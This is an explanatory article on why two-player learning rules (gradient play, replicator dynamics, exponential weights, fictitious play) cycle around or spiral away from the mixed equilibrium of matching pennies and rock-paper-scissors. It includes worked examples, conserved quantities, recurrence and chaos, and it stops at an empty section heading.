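# Cycling and non-convergence of two-player learning around a central mixed equilibrium

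## Which games, learning rules and kinds of convergence are in question?

Learning in games is the branch of game theory that studies players who play the same game repeatedly and adjust their strategies according to what has worked. A central question is whether such players end up at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. They often do, but in some very simple games each player's adjustment changes what works for the other, and the pair of strategies circles the game's only equilibrium or drifts away from it. The clearest cases are games whose equilibrium lies in the middle of the strategy space, where each player plays every action with positive probability.

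### Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin. The matcher wins if the coins show the same face, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The matcher's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Matcher (rows), mismatcher (columns) | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The game is zero-sum, since one player's gain is always the other's loss. No pair of definite choices can last, because whoever has just lost wants to switch, so an equilibrium requires mixed strategies. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a mixed strategy as non-negative weights on a player's actions that add up to one. The weights act as probabilities. Let x be the matcher's probability of heads and y the mismatcher's. Heads then earns the matcher y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1 on average and tails earns 1 − 2y, so heads earns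 4y − 2 more than tails. For the mismatcher, heads earns 2 − 4x more than tails.

Nash's paper also shows that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if every action a player uses is a best reply to the other player's strategy. At x = y = ½ both differences are zero, so heads and tails are equally good replies for both players and this pair is an equilibrium. It is the only one. If y were above ½, the matcher would have to play heads and the mismatcher would have to answer with tails, making y equal to 0 and contradicting the assumption. A y below ½ leads to a similar contradiction. If y is ½, the mismatcher is mixing, which is a best reply only if x is also ½.

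Rock-paper-scissors has three actions. The table gives the row player's payoff; the column player receives the opposite.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the expected payoffs are s − p for rock, r − s for paper and p − r for scissors. If the probabilities are equal, all three payoffs are zero, so again every action is a best reply. The game favours neither player, so an equilibrium strategy must keep the opponent's expected payoff from every action at or below zero. This requires s ≤ p ≤ r ≤ s, so the three probabilities must be equal.

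Both games therefore have a single equilibrium, which is central and mixed. At this equilibrium, each player is indifferent between all its actions, so it has no positive reason to keep to the equilibrium probabilities. For the matcher, ½ is special only because the mismatcher can exploit any other value.

### Two meanings of "symmetric"

Writers call both rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies symmetric, but in different senses. Rock-paper-scissors is exchange-symmetric, meaning that each player faces the same payoff table after they swap roles. If the row player's payoff matrix is A, the column player's is the transpose of A. Matching pennies does not meet this condition. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, points out that players of an exchange-symmetric game must receive the same payoff when they choose the same action. Every outcome of matching pennies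 gives one player +1 and the other −1, so relabelling the actions cannot make the game exchange-symmetric.

Matching pennies is nevertheless fair, and a looser definition of symmetry captures this. If the players swap roles and the new matcher also swaps the labels "heads" and "tails", the result is the original game. Nash's definition of a symmetry included such changes, since it allowed any rearrangement of players and actions that preserves the payoffs.

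The difference is easiest to see by plotting (x, y) on a square. In a two-action exchange-symmetric game, swapping seats sends (x, y) to (y, x), a reflection in the diagonal. This leaves every point on the diagonal unchanged, so two players with an equal start, meaning the same initial strategy and the same rule, stay on the diagonal forever. In matching pennies, swapping and relabelling sends (x, y) to (1 − y, x), a quarter turn about the centre, which leaves only the centre unchanged. Two players who both begin at 0.7 move apart immediately, because the matcher moves up and the mismatcher moves down. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that all its symmetries leave unchanged, so in matching pennies that equilibrium must be the centre.

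No exchange-symmetric two-action game has a mixed equilibrium as its only equilibrium. Suppose a player who chooses action 1 earns a against action 1 and b against action 2, and a player who chooses action 2 earns c and d respectively. The equilibria depend only on a − c, the advantage of action 1 when the opponent plays action 1, and b − d, its advantage when the opponent plays action 2.

| a − c | b − d | Kind of game | Equilibria |
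|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | action 1 always better | both play 1 |
| − | − | action 2 always better | both play 2 |
| + | − | coordination | both play 1; both play 2; one mixed |
| − | + | anti-coordination (hawk-dove) | one plays 1 and the other 2, either way round; one mixed |

Herold and Kuzmics (2024), in *Farkas' Lemma and Complete Indifference*, show that the mixed equilibrium requires the two differences to have opposite signs. Opposite signs also guarantee two pure equilibria, in which each player chooses a definite action. A pure equilibrium exists even when payoffs tie. If a ≥ c, both playing 1 is an equilibrium, and if d ≥ b, both playing 2 is an equilibrium. If neither holds, then c > a and b > d, and it is an equilibrium for one player to choose 1 and the other 2. *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* (Cheng, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) states that a symmetric game with two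 strategies must have a pure equilibrium, whatever the number of players. Herold and Kuzmics find that dropping exchange symmetry adds only one kind of two-action game with a fully mixed equilibrium, the matching-pennies kind.

The smallest exchange-symmetric games with only a central mixed equilibrium thus have three actions, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard one. Setting aside ties, Herold and Kuzmics identify six families of three-action games whose only *symmetric* equilibrium is fully mixed. In four of the families, the best replies run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and there is no pure equilibrium. In the other two, a pair of actions are best replies to each other, so there are also equilibria where the players choose different actions. *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2011) shows that an exchange-symmetric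 zero-sum game lacks a pure equilibrium exactly when it is a generalised rock-paper-scissors, a game where every action loses to some other.

### Four learning rules

Suppose the matcher plays heads with probability x = 0.6 and the mismatcher plays heads with probability y = 0.7. The matcher's expected payoff is then 4(0.7) − 2 = 0.8 higher from heads than from tails, and the mismatcher's is 0.4 lower. Each of the four rules uses these two differences to update the players' strategies.

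Under gradient play, each player moves its strategy in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest, by an amount that a step size η controls:

x(t+1) = x(t) + η(4y(t) − 2)

y(t+1) = y(t) + η(2 − 4x(t))

With η = 0.1, x rises to 0.68 and y falls to 0.66. If a step would take x or y outside the range from 0 to 1, it stops at the edge. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) analyse this rule for all two-action games in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*. They point out that it makes strong assumptions, since both players must know the payoffs and see the probabilities that the opponent used in the previous round, not just which side of the coin came up.

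The replicator dynamics come from evolutionary biology and run in continuous time. An action's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the action's advantage over the player's average payoff. In matching pennies the rule reduces to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x)

At the example point, x grows at the rate 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192 and y shrinks at the rate 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084. After 0.1 time units, x is about 0.619 and y is about 0.692. The factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) slow movement near the edges, and an action with probability zero stays at zero.

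Exponential weights is the step-by-step counterpart. A player multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × the action's payoff) and rescales so that the total is one. With two actions it is simpler to follow the odds:

x(t+1)/(1 − x(t+1)) = [x(t)/(1 − x(t))] × exp(η(4y(t) − 2))

The matcher's odds on heads are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For η = 0.1 they become 1.5 × exp(0.08) ≈ 1.625, so x is about 0.619. The mismatcher's odds go from 2.333 to 2.242, so y is about 0.692. The replicator estimate was the same to three decimals, as expected, because exponential weights becomes the replicator dynamics as the step size shrinks to zero. Exponential weights is also called *Hedge* and *multiplicative weights update*. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) uses both names and also interprets the probabilities as the shares of a large population that follow each strategy.

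Fictitious play works from the whole record. Each player computes how often the opponent has chosen each action so far and plays a best reply to those frequencies. Take a record of ten rounds, however it came about, in which the matcher has shown heads six times and the mismatcher seven times. Against seven heads and three tails, heads would have earned the matcher 7 − 3 = 4 and tails −4. These totals are the actions' scores. The matcher plays heads. For the mismatcher, heads has a score of −2 and tails +2, so the mismatcher plays tails. Both have now shown heads in 7 rounds out of 11, a frequency of 0.636. As a formula, with x̄ for the matcher's past frequency of heads and b for its best reply (1 for heads, 0 for tails),

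x̄(t+1) = x̄(t) + (b − x̄(t))/(t + 1)

and likewise for the mismatcher. The step shrinks as the record grows, with no η to set. When two scores tie, some separate tie-breaking rule has to decide. The order of moves can vary as well. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, treated one version where both players update at once and another where they take turns, and remarked that taking turns seemed faster in numerical examples. George Brown, who proposed the procedure, had the players take turns, according to Berger, in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*. Modern work mostly has them update together, and "fictitious play" means that version here.

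The four rules are more alike than their formulas suggest, because each converts the same quantity, D, into a probability of heads. D is the lead of heads over tails in the matcher's scores, counted from a start at x = ½.

| Rule | Probability of heads when heads leads by D |
|---|---|
| Gradient play | ½ + ηD, while this lies between 0 and 1 |
| Replicator dynamics | 1/(1 + exp(−D)), with D changing continuously |
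| Exponential weights | 1/(1 + exp(−ηD)) |
| Fictitious play | 1 if D is positive, 0 if D is negative |

In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) describe the replicator dynamics as applying a smooth maximum to the accumulated payoffs and fictitious play as applying a hard maximum. Fictitious play also has a continuous-time version, the best-response dynamics, in which a player's strategy moves steadily towards the player's current best reply. As η grows, the smooth curve for exponential weights approaches the jump of fictitious play. In *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) use the same limit to connect fictitious play with gradient descent, their name for a form of gradient play.

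The rule that Lazarsfeld and colleagues use differs from that of Singh and colleagues in how it behaves at the edge of the square, where a player's strategy is 0 or 1. It keeps adding to the scores there, so a player who has built up a large lead for heads starts playing tails again only after that lead has worn down. Under Singh and colleagues' rule, the strategy leaves the edge as soon as the payoff difference changes sign.

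### Three senses of convergence, and regret

Biggar and Papadimitriou note that if the replicator or best-response dynamics start with every action having positive probability and converge to a single point, that point must be a Nash equilibrium. Singh and colleagues prove a similar result for gradient play with infinitesimal steps. So in a game whose only equilibrium is central, the strategies either converge to that equilibrium or do not converge to any point.

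"Converge" can refer to the current strategies or to their time averages, and the two can behave differently. Suppose that in matching pennies the player who has just lost always switches. Play then cycles through heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads, with the matcher's choice listed first. Current play never settles, but each player shows heads in exactly half the rounds of each cycle, so the averages converge to the equilibrium. Researchers often call convergence of the current strategies "last-iterate" convergence. Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025) stress in *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games* that a guarantee about averages does not extend to play in any given round.

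The duality gap measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium in a zero-sum game. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply while the other's strategy stays fixed. In matching pennies it equals |2x − 1| + |2y − 1|, so the pair (0.6, 0.7) has a gap of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. One can compute the gap for current strategies or for averages. In the four-round cycle, the gap is 2 in every round, the largest value possible, and 0 for the averages.

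Regret connects the averages with what the players earned. A player's regret after T rounds is the total that the best single action in hindsight would have earned, minus the total that the player did earn. In the earlier record of ten rounds, the matcher played heads six times and the mismatcher seven. The matcher's best single action was therefore heads, which would have earned 4, and the mismatcher's was tails, which would have earned 2. If the coins matched five times, both players broke even, so their regrets are 4 and 2, for a total of 6. If the coins matched nine times, the matcher earned 8 and the mismatcher lost 8, so their regrets are −4 and 10, and the total is still 6.

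This holds in general because the players' actual earnings in a zero-sum game cancel when their regrets are added, leaving the sum of their best scores. Dividing each score by T gives an average payoff against the opponent's average strategy, and the sum of these payoffs is the duality gap of the averages. In the example, 6/10 = 0.6, which is the gap at (0.6, 0.7). So if total regret grows more slowly than T, the gap of the averages shrinks to zero. Lazarsfeld and colleagues state the rate as total regret divided by T.

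*A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) recalls that exponential weights in continuous time (the replicator dynamics) keeps a player's regret below a fixed constant, so in a zero-sum game the gap of the averages falls at least as fast as a constant divided by T. Fictitious play has no such bound against an arbitrary opponent. Its next move is predictable, so a mismatcher who knows that the matcher uses it can win every round, which makes the matcher's regret grow at least as fast as T. But when both players use fictitious play, the gap of the averages goes to zero in every finite zero-sum game, by Robinson's theorem.

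This argument depends on the players' payoffs cancelling out, which they don't do outside zero-sum games. Wang and colleagues explain that low regret then ensures only that average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play from which neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Such a pattern need not be a Nash equilibrium. In Shapley's 1964 game, a three-action relative of rock-paper-scissors, even the time averages of fictitious play do not converge.

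## Why do the players circle the equilibrium instead of reaching it?

In matching pennies, the matcher moves towards what the mismatcher is doing, while the mismatcher moves away from what the matcher is doing. When both adjust continuously, they keep circling the equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamics, one can calculate their exact path, the time each circuit takes and their average position over it. If the same players learn in steps of fixed size instead, they spiral outwards.

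### A product that never changes

Heads beats the matcher's average payoff by its lead over tails, 4y − 2, times the probability of tails, 1 − x. Multiplying by x gives the matcher's replicator equation, and the mismatcher's follows in the same way. With x′ and y′ for the rates of change, they are

x′ = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

y′ = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2)

Suppose both players start with a probability of heads above ½. The matcher does better with heads and plays it more, while the mismatcher plays it less. Once y falls below ½, the matcher starts to play heads less too. When x then drops below ½, the mismatcher does better with heads again, and y begins to rise. On a plot with x across and y upwards, the point (x, y) moves clockwise around the centre.

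The signs alone do not settle whether the path closes, winds inwards or winds outwards. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) does. It is easiest to take the logarithm and follow each player's part separately:

rate of change of ln[x(1 − x)] = (1 − 2x)(4y − 2) = −2(2x − 1)(2y − 1)

rate of change of ln[y(1 − y)] = −(1 − 2y)(4x − 2) = +2(2x − 1)(2y − 1)

The two rates cancel at every moment, so the product keeps its starting value. It is largest at the centre, where it equals 1/16, and zero on the edges of the square. Its logarithm is strictly concave, so the points with any given value between 0 and 1/16 form a single closed curve around the centre. No point on such a curve is at rest, so the players go all the way round and return to where they began. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, plot these orbits and note that every interior starting point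 lies on a periodic orbit.

If the players start at x = 0.6 and y = 0.7, as in the earlier example, the product is 0.24 × 0.21 = 0.0504. When y passes through ½, x(1 − x) must equal 0.2016, so x is either 0.28 or 0.72. Those are the extremes of the matcher's strategy, and the mismatcher's are the same. The duality gap swings between 0.44 and about 0.64. Players who start nearer the centre follow a smaller loop. The equilibrium is therefore stable in a weak sense, because players who start close to it stay close, but they come no closer in the long run.

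### Circles under gradient play

Gradient play in continuous time lacks the factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y). With u = x − ½ and v = y − ½, its equations are u′ = 4v and v′ = −4u. The squared distance from the centre, u² + v², changes at the rate 2u(4v) + 2v(−4u) = 0, so the orbits are circles. Each orbit takes π/2 units of time, whatever its size.

This holds as long as the circle has a radius of at most ½, so that it fits inside the square. Players who start further out run into an edge. In Singh and colleagues' version of the rule, the player who reaches the limit stops there, and the pair slides along the edge until the other player reaches ½. The pair then leaves the edge and stays on the circle of radius ½.

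### Why nothing pulls the players inwards

The matcher's incentive to play heads, 4y − 2, depends on the opponent's probability of heads, y, but not on its own, x. A player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so raising x from 0.5 to 0.7 doesn't make heads less attractive to the matcher. To settle down, the matcher would need a reason to slow as it moved away from ½. In matching pennies, the only correction comes through the opponent, a quarter of a cycle late. When y falls below ½ and gives the matcher a reason to turn back, x is already at its maximum.

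Near the equilibrium, a two-by-two matrix describes how a small change in each player's position affects each player's velocity. The diagonal entries, which give a player's effect on its own velocity, are zero at any fully mixed equilibrium of a two-action game, so the matrix's two eigenvalues add up to zero. *Dynamics of Learning and Iterated Games* (van Strien, 2024) uses this to show that, apart from degenerate cases, only two patterns are possible under the replicator dynamics, and neither attracts play from all sides. One is a saddle, which draws play in along one direction and pushes it out along another, and it occurs in coordination and anti-coordination games. The other is rotation, which occurs in games of the matching-pennies kind, even if the stakes are unequal.

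Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, turn the contrast into a general way of splitting up games. They take the corresponding matrix for gradient play and write it as the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric matrix, which is always possible in exactly one way. For a two-action game with its mixed equilibrium at the centre, the parts of the payoffs that affect the players' choices are a·uv for one player and b·uv for the other. Gradient play then gives

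u′ = av = ½(a + b)v + ½(a − b)v

v′ = bu = ½(a + b)u − ½(a − b)u

The terms with a + b are the potential part. Alone, they would make both players climb the same function, ½(a + b)uv, as if they shared a payoff. The terms with a − b are the rotational part.

| Game with payoffs +1 and −1 | a and b | Potential part, ½(a + b) | Rotational part, ½(a − b) | Gradient play from most starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
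| Matching pennies | 4 and −4 | 0 | 4 | circles the centre |
| Coordination | 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 | runs to a corner where the actions agree |
| Anti-coordination | −4 and −4 | −4 | 0 | runs to a corner where the actions differ |

A learner that follows the gradient of one fixed function cannot cycle, because the function's value keeps rising along the learner's path. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, stress that this guarantee does not carry over to games. Each player follows the gradient of its own payoff, but the combined motion need not be the gradient of any function, so periodic orbits are possible.

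Letcher and colleagues call a purely rotational game Hamiltonian, after the branch of mechanics in which a system's total energy stays constant. They prove that half the squared speed of the players' joint motion, the game's equivalent of energy, stays constant because the motion is always at right angles to the direction in which this quantity increases fastest. In unconstrained matching pennies, the players therefore circle the equilibrium at constant speed.

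The cycling depends on linear payoffs as much as on the conflict of interests. Letcher and colleagues show that unconstrained two-player games with payoffs linear in each player's strategy are Hamiltonian exactly when they are zero-sum. Without linearity, the two properties are no longer equivalent. In one of their examples, the first player chooses x to minimise x² + y² and the second chooses y to maximise it. This game is zero-sum but has no rotational part, so x goes straight to zero and y moves away from it.

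### How long one round takes

Close to the centre, the factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) are both about ¼, so the replicator equations become u′ = v and v′ = −u. One cycle then takes 2π, or about 6.28, units of time. Larger orbits take longer because those factors shrink near the edges, which slows the players.

The log-odds D = ln[x/(1 − x)] can be used to estimate how long a round takes. Under the replicator dynamics, D is also the lead of heads over tails in the matcher's scores. Its rate of change is x′ divided by x(1 − x), which equals 4y − 2, so D never moves faster than 2. On an orbit that comes within a small distance ε of certainty, D rises from zero to about ln(1/ε), falls back through zero to about −ln(1/ε), and returns to zero, covering a total distance of about 4 ln(1/ε). The mismatcher is close to certainty for most of that time, so D moves at a speed near 2 and the round takes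 roughly 2 ln(1/ε).

Integrating the equations gives an exact period of 4K(1 − 2ε), where K is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind, which also gives the period of a pendulum. For small ε, the period is about 2 ln(1/ε) + 2.77.

| Smallest probability that either action reaches (ε) | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| just under 0.5 | 6.28 |
| 0.28 (the orbit through x = 0.6, y = 0.7) | 6.63 |
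| 0.1 | 7.98 |
| 0.01 | 12.1 |
| 0.0001 | 21.2 |
| 0.000001 | 30.4 |

If an orbit passes a hundred times closer to certainty, the players take only about 9.2 time units longer to complete it. They slow down near the edges, but they never get stuck there on any one orbit.

### The average over a round is the equilibrium

We can also use the equation D′ = 4y − 2 to find the time average of y without solving for the path. Over one full cycle, x returns to its starting value, and so does D. The integral of 4y − 2 over the cycle is therefore zero, so the average of y is exactly ½. The same argument with the mismatcher's log-odds shows that x also averages ½. This holds for every orbit, including those on which the players' probabilities are near 0 or 1 most of the time.

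If the averaging stops partway through a round, the average is off by the change in D divided by 4t, where t is the time elapsed. D stays within fixed limits, so the error shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t. On the orbit through (0.6, 0.7), the error is below 0.005 after 100 units of time.

Over a full cycle, each player's average payoff also equals its equilibrium payoff. The matcher's payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1), which is −½ times the rate of change of ln[x(1 − x)], so it integrates to zero over the cycle. But the payoff at a given moment can be far from zero. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, make this point about rock-paper-scissors, where payoffs also average to the equilibrium level, and conclude that a risk-averse player would prefer the equilibrium.

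### Why volume stays constant

When players have more than two actions each, play may not follow closed curves. In rock-paper-scissors, each player has two score differences, such as paper's lead over rock and scissors' lead over rock, so the state of play has four dimensions. One conserved quantity reduces these to three. The argument for cycling then also needs a result usually credited to Ilan Eshel and Ethan Akin, which is that learning moves and deforms a region of starting points in the space of score differences but never changes its volume.

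We can see why in matching pennies by plotting the matcher's score lead D horizontally and the mismatcher's score lead E vertically, and following a small square patch of starting points. The speed at which D changes depends only on the mismatcher's strategy, which depends only on E. So at any instant, all the points in a horizontal row of the patch move sideways at the same speed, like a card sliding in a deck. Similarly, all the points in a column move up or down at the same speed. These movements change the patch's shape but not its area.

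The general proof uses Liouville's formula, which gives the rate at which a moving region's volume changes. The rate is found by adding up how fast each coordinate's velocity changes with that coordinate, then integrating the sum over the region. Here the coordinates are the players' score differences, which grow at rates that a player's own strategy does not affect, so every term in the sum is zero and the volume stays constant. A region that shrank towards a single point would lose volume, so under the replicator dynamics no fully mixed equilibrium of a finite two-player game, zero-sum or not, can attract all the points around it.

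The proof needs some care when the game is unchanged by swapping the players and both start with the same strategy, because their strategies then remain identical. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove that under the replicator dynamics volume stays constant in this case if and only if the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, allowing for extra payoffs that depend only on what the opponent does. They illustrate the result with a square of starting points in rock-paper-scissors. The orbits have different periods, so by time 225 the square has stretched into a long spiral, but its estimated area has not changed.

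Another condition is perfect memory, which means that the scores keep old payoffs at full weight. In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield found that if memories fade, the dynamics generally become dissipative, meaning that volumes shrink.

### Poincaré recurrence

Constant volume alone does not rule out convergence. A region could keep its volume while drifting to infinity in score space, and the strategies would then settle on definite actions, as they do in coordination games. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) show that this drift cannot happen in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, for a whole family of learning rules.

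The family is called "follow the regularised leader". At each moment a player chooses the mixed strategy that maximises its total score minus a penalty h, a strictly convex function that is usually smaller for strategies near the middle. If h is the sum of p ln p over the action probabilities p, the rule is the replicator dynamics. If h is half the sum of their squares, the rule is the version of gradient play in which the scores keep growing at the edge. The two players may use different penalties.

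The proof rests on a quantity G. For each player, take the largest value that score minus penalty can reach, and subtract the score of that player's equilibrium strategy. G is the sum of these differences over the two players. Its rate of change turns out to be the sum of two payoff gaps:

(what player 1 earns now − what its equilibrium strategy would earn now)

\+ (what player 2 earns now − what its equilibrium strategy would earn now)

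The players' actual earnings sum to zero because the game is zero-sum. The equilibrium strategies' earnings also sum to zero when the equilibrium is fully mixed. Each player's equilibrium strategy then makes the opponent indifferent between all its actions, so the strategy earns the same amount whatever the opponent does. That amount is the value of the game for player 1 and minus that value for player 2. Since both sums are always zero, G never changes.

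In matching pennies under the replicator dynamics, G equals −½ ln[x(1 − x)y(1 − y)], a function of the conserved product. Under gradient play inside the square, G is the squared distance from the centre, up to a constant. For the replicator dynamics in general, G differs only by a constant from the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the equilibrium and the current strategies, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

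Because G is constant, the differences between the actions' scores also stay within fixed bounds. The equilibrium gives every action positive probability, so G would grow without limit if any of these differences did.

Henri Poincaré's recurrence theorem of 1890 then implies that almost every orbit comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. A small ball of starting points keeps the same volume as it moves, and it stays within a bounded region. Its images after one unit of time, two units, and so on therefore cannot all be separate. Two of them must overlap, and running time backwards shows that some later image overlaps the original ball. Repeating the argument with smaller and smaller balls gives the theorem.

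The bounded score differences also extend the result about averages, because they shrink to zero when divided by the time elapsed. In the long run, the opponent's average strategy therefore makes all of a player's actions equally good. When this is true for both players, the pair of averages is an equilibrium. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared (2020)* also reports recurrent play with converging averages, both for networks of players with rescaled zero-sum payoffs and for a rock-paper-scissors game whose payoffs change as the players learn.

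### What recurrence leaves open

Play returns to its starting point, which need not be near the equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamics, play's divergence from the equilibrium stays constant, which keeps play away from it. The recurrence theorem sets no limit on how long a return takes.

A recurrent orbit also doesn't have to be periodic. It may return close to its starting point without ever repeating exactly. Boone and Piliouras found that recurrence alone was not enough to prove that all orbits close, even in two dimensions, where there is little room for complicated motion. Their counterexample is a rotating plane in which the motion slows to a halt at one point on certain circles. Nearly every orbit is a full circle, but an orbit on one of those circles approaches the stopping point and never passes it. They also had to use the constant divergence to prove that every interior orbit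 of rock-paper-scissors with an equal start is periodic.

"Almost every" leaves out sets of starting points with zero volume. Equal starts form such a set, so Boone and Piliouras needed a separate proof for them. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that when a game has no fully mixed equilibrium, G falls and the probabilities of actions that no equilibrium uses go to zero. The remaining actions may keep cycling. Boone and Piliouras add a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors, Fork, which loses 10 to each of the others. With an equal start at ¼ on every action, play converges to the equilibrium, which puts ⅓ on each of the three original actions. If rock starts at 3/16 and paper at 5/16 instead, Fork's probability still goes to zero, but the other three actions cycle forever.

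Low regret is not enough to tell which of these patterns has occurred. Like the replicator dynamics, every rule in the family keeps regret bounded. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that convergent, recurrent and chaotic play can all have equally good regret.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Sato and colleagues simulated the replicator dynamics for two players who learn rock-paper-scissors separately. They varied the payoff from a tie, which one player gained and the other lost, so the game stayed zero-sum and its only equilibrium stayed at a probability of ⅓ for each action. In every run, both players began by playing rock with probability 0.5. One player began with paper and scissors at 0.25 each, while the other's starting probability of paper ranged from 0.01 to 0.25 across runs.

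In the ordinary game, where ties have a payoff of zero, Sato and colleagues saw only regular orbits. These were quasi-periodic, meaning that they combined cycles of different frequencies and never exactly repeated. With a tie payoff of 0.25 some orbits became chaotic, and with 0.5 more did. The largest Lyapunov exponent measures chaos as the average rate at which tiny differences between neighbouring orbits grow. For the orbit that started with paper at 0.01, it was about 0.049 at the lower tie payoff, so small differences grew by a factor of e roughly every 20 units of time. For the orbit that started with paper at 0.05, it was close to zero at both tie payoffs. Regular and chaotic orbits were finely interwoven, and Sato and colleagues say that one cannot predict which kind a given starting point will produce.

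The evidence for chaos in rock-paper-scissors in this work was numerical, and the standard game showed no chaos, although *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* describes the work as an analytical demonstration. Matching pennies cannot be chaotic in continuous time because its conserved product confines each orbit to a single curve.

The chaotic orbits obey the same laws as the regular ones. Their Lyapunov exponents add up to zero because volume is constant, so stretching in one direction is matched by equal squeezing in another. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* notes that these orbits keep a constant divergence from the equilibrium, that the system is recurrent, and that its unpredictability does not lower the players' average payoffs.

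Sato and colleagues think that the unpredictability of chaotic play may be what allows it to last. An opponent with even a crude ability to extrapolate could predict and exploit a player on a regular orbit, but predictions of a chaotic orbit soon fail. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, because a regular cycle gives each player a reason to stop using the rule that produces it.

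## What changes when the players learn in discrete steps?

Closed orbits require players who adjust continuously. Players who adjust once a round move in a straight line until the next round while the orbit curves away, so each step ends slightly outside the orbit on which it began. These errors all point outwards, so they never cancel.

### From circle to spiral

Take gradient play in matching pennies, with both players moving at once, and measure strategies as deviations from one half, u = x − ½ and v = y − ½. One round changes them to

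u(t+1) = u(t) + 4ηv(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) − 4ηu(t)

If we square both lines and add them, the terms in uv cancel, and the new squared distance from the centre is (1 + 16η²)(u² + v²). Geometrically, the step is tangent to the circle and 4η times as long as the radius, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance grows by the same factor everywhere on the circle.

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) prove this in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* for a simplified version of the game, in which one player picks a number x to minimise xy and the other picks y to maximise it. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by exactly 1 + η². In matching pennies the factor is 1 + 16η², because the payoff is 4uv, which makes every step four times as long. They were studying pairs of neural networks that train against each other and often oscillate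 instead of settling.

With η = 0.05, the squared distance grows by 4% a round and the distance by about 2%. Players who start at x = 0.6 and y = 0.5 move as follows.

| Round | x | y | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.480 | 0.102 |
| 2 | 0.596 | 0.460 | 0.104 |
| 32 | 0.687 | 0.494 | 0.187 |
| 82 | 0.057 | 0.730 | 0.499 |

Each round turns the pair by about 11.3 degrees, so one lap takes about 32 rounds, and the distance nearly doubles each lap. After about 82 rounds, or just over two and a half laps, the distance has grown from 0.1 to 0.5, and the players begin to hit the edges of the square.

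In Singh and colleagues' version of the rule, the pair later leaves the edge but spirals outwards into the next one. If the scores keep growing at the edge, play is confined more tightly. For rock-paper-scissors with an equal start, Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that every strategy after some threshold lies on the boundary, where at least one action has probability zero. This extends an earlier result for two-action games.

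Players who update simultaneously are using Euler's method from numerical analysis. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) points out that players who take turns are using a better method, of a kind astronomers use to compute planetary orbits, and that their play stays bounded.

### Why energy cannot fall

The argument carries over to exponential weights and other rules if we follow the players' scores instead of their strategies. In continuous time, the quantity G stays constant because the scores always move at right angles to the direction in which G rises fastest. G plays the part of an energy. It is also convex, or bowl-shaped, so its graph never dips below any of its tangent planes. For a step along the tangent, this gives

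G(after) ≥ G(before) + (slope of G) · (step) = G(before)

The second term vanishes because the slope and the step are at right angles. Nothing in this inequality limits the size of η.

How fast the energy grows depends on the shape of the bowl. *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022) states that the growth is exponential if G is strongly convex, meaning its curvature never falls below some positive level. Unconstrained gradient play meets this condition because its energy is the squared distance. Under exponential weights, the bowl is round near the equilibrium, but its sides become almost straight further out. A step along a straight side adds almost no energy, so the growth slows as the players approach pure strategies.

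In matching pennies under exponential weights, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) falls whenever G rises. From x = 0.6 and y = 0.7, one step with η = 0.1 lowers the product from 0.0504 to 0.0503. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fully mixed equilibrium rises by the same amount as the energy, so the current strategies move away from equilibrium by this measure.

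### Repulsion to the boundary

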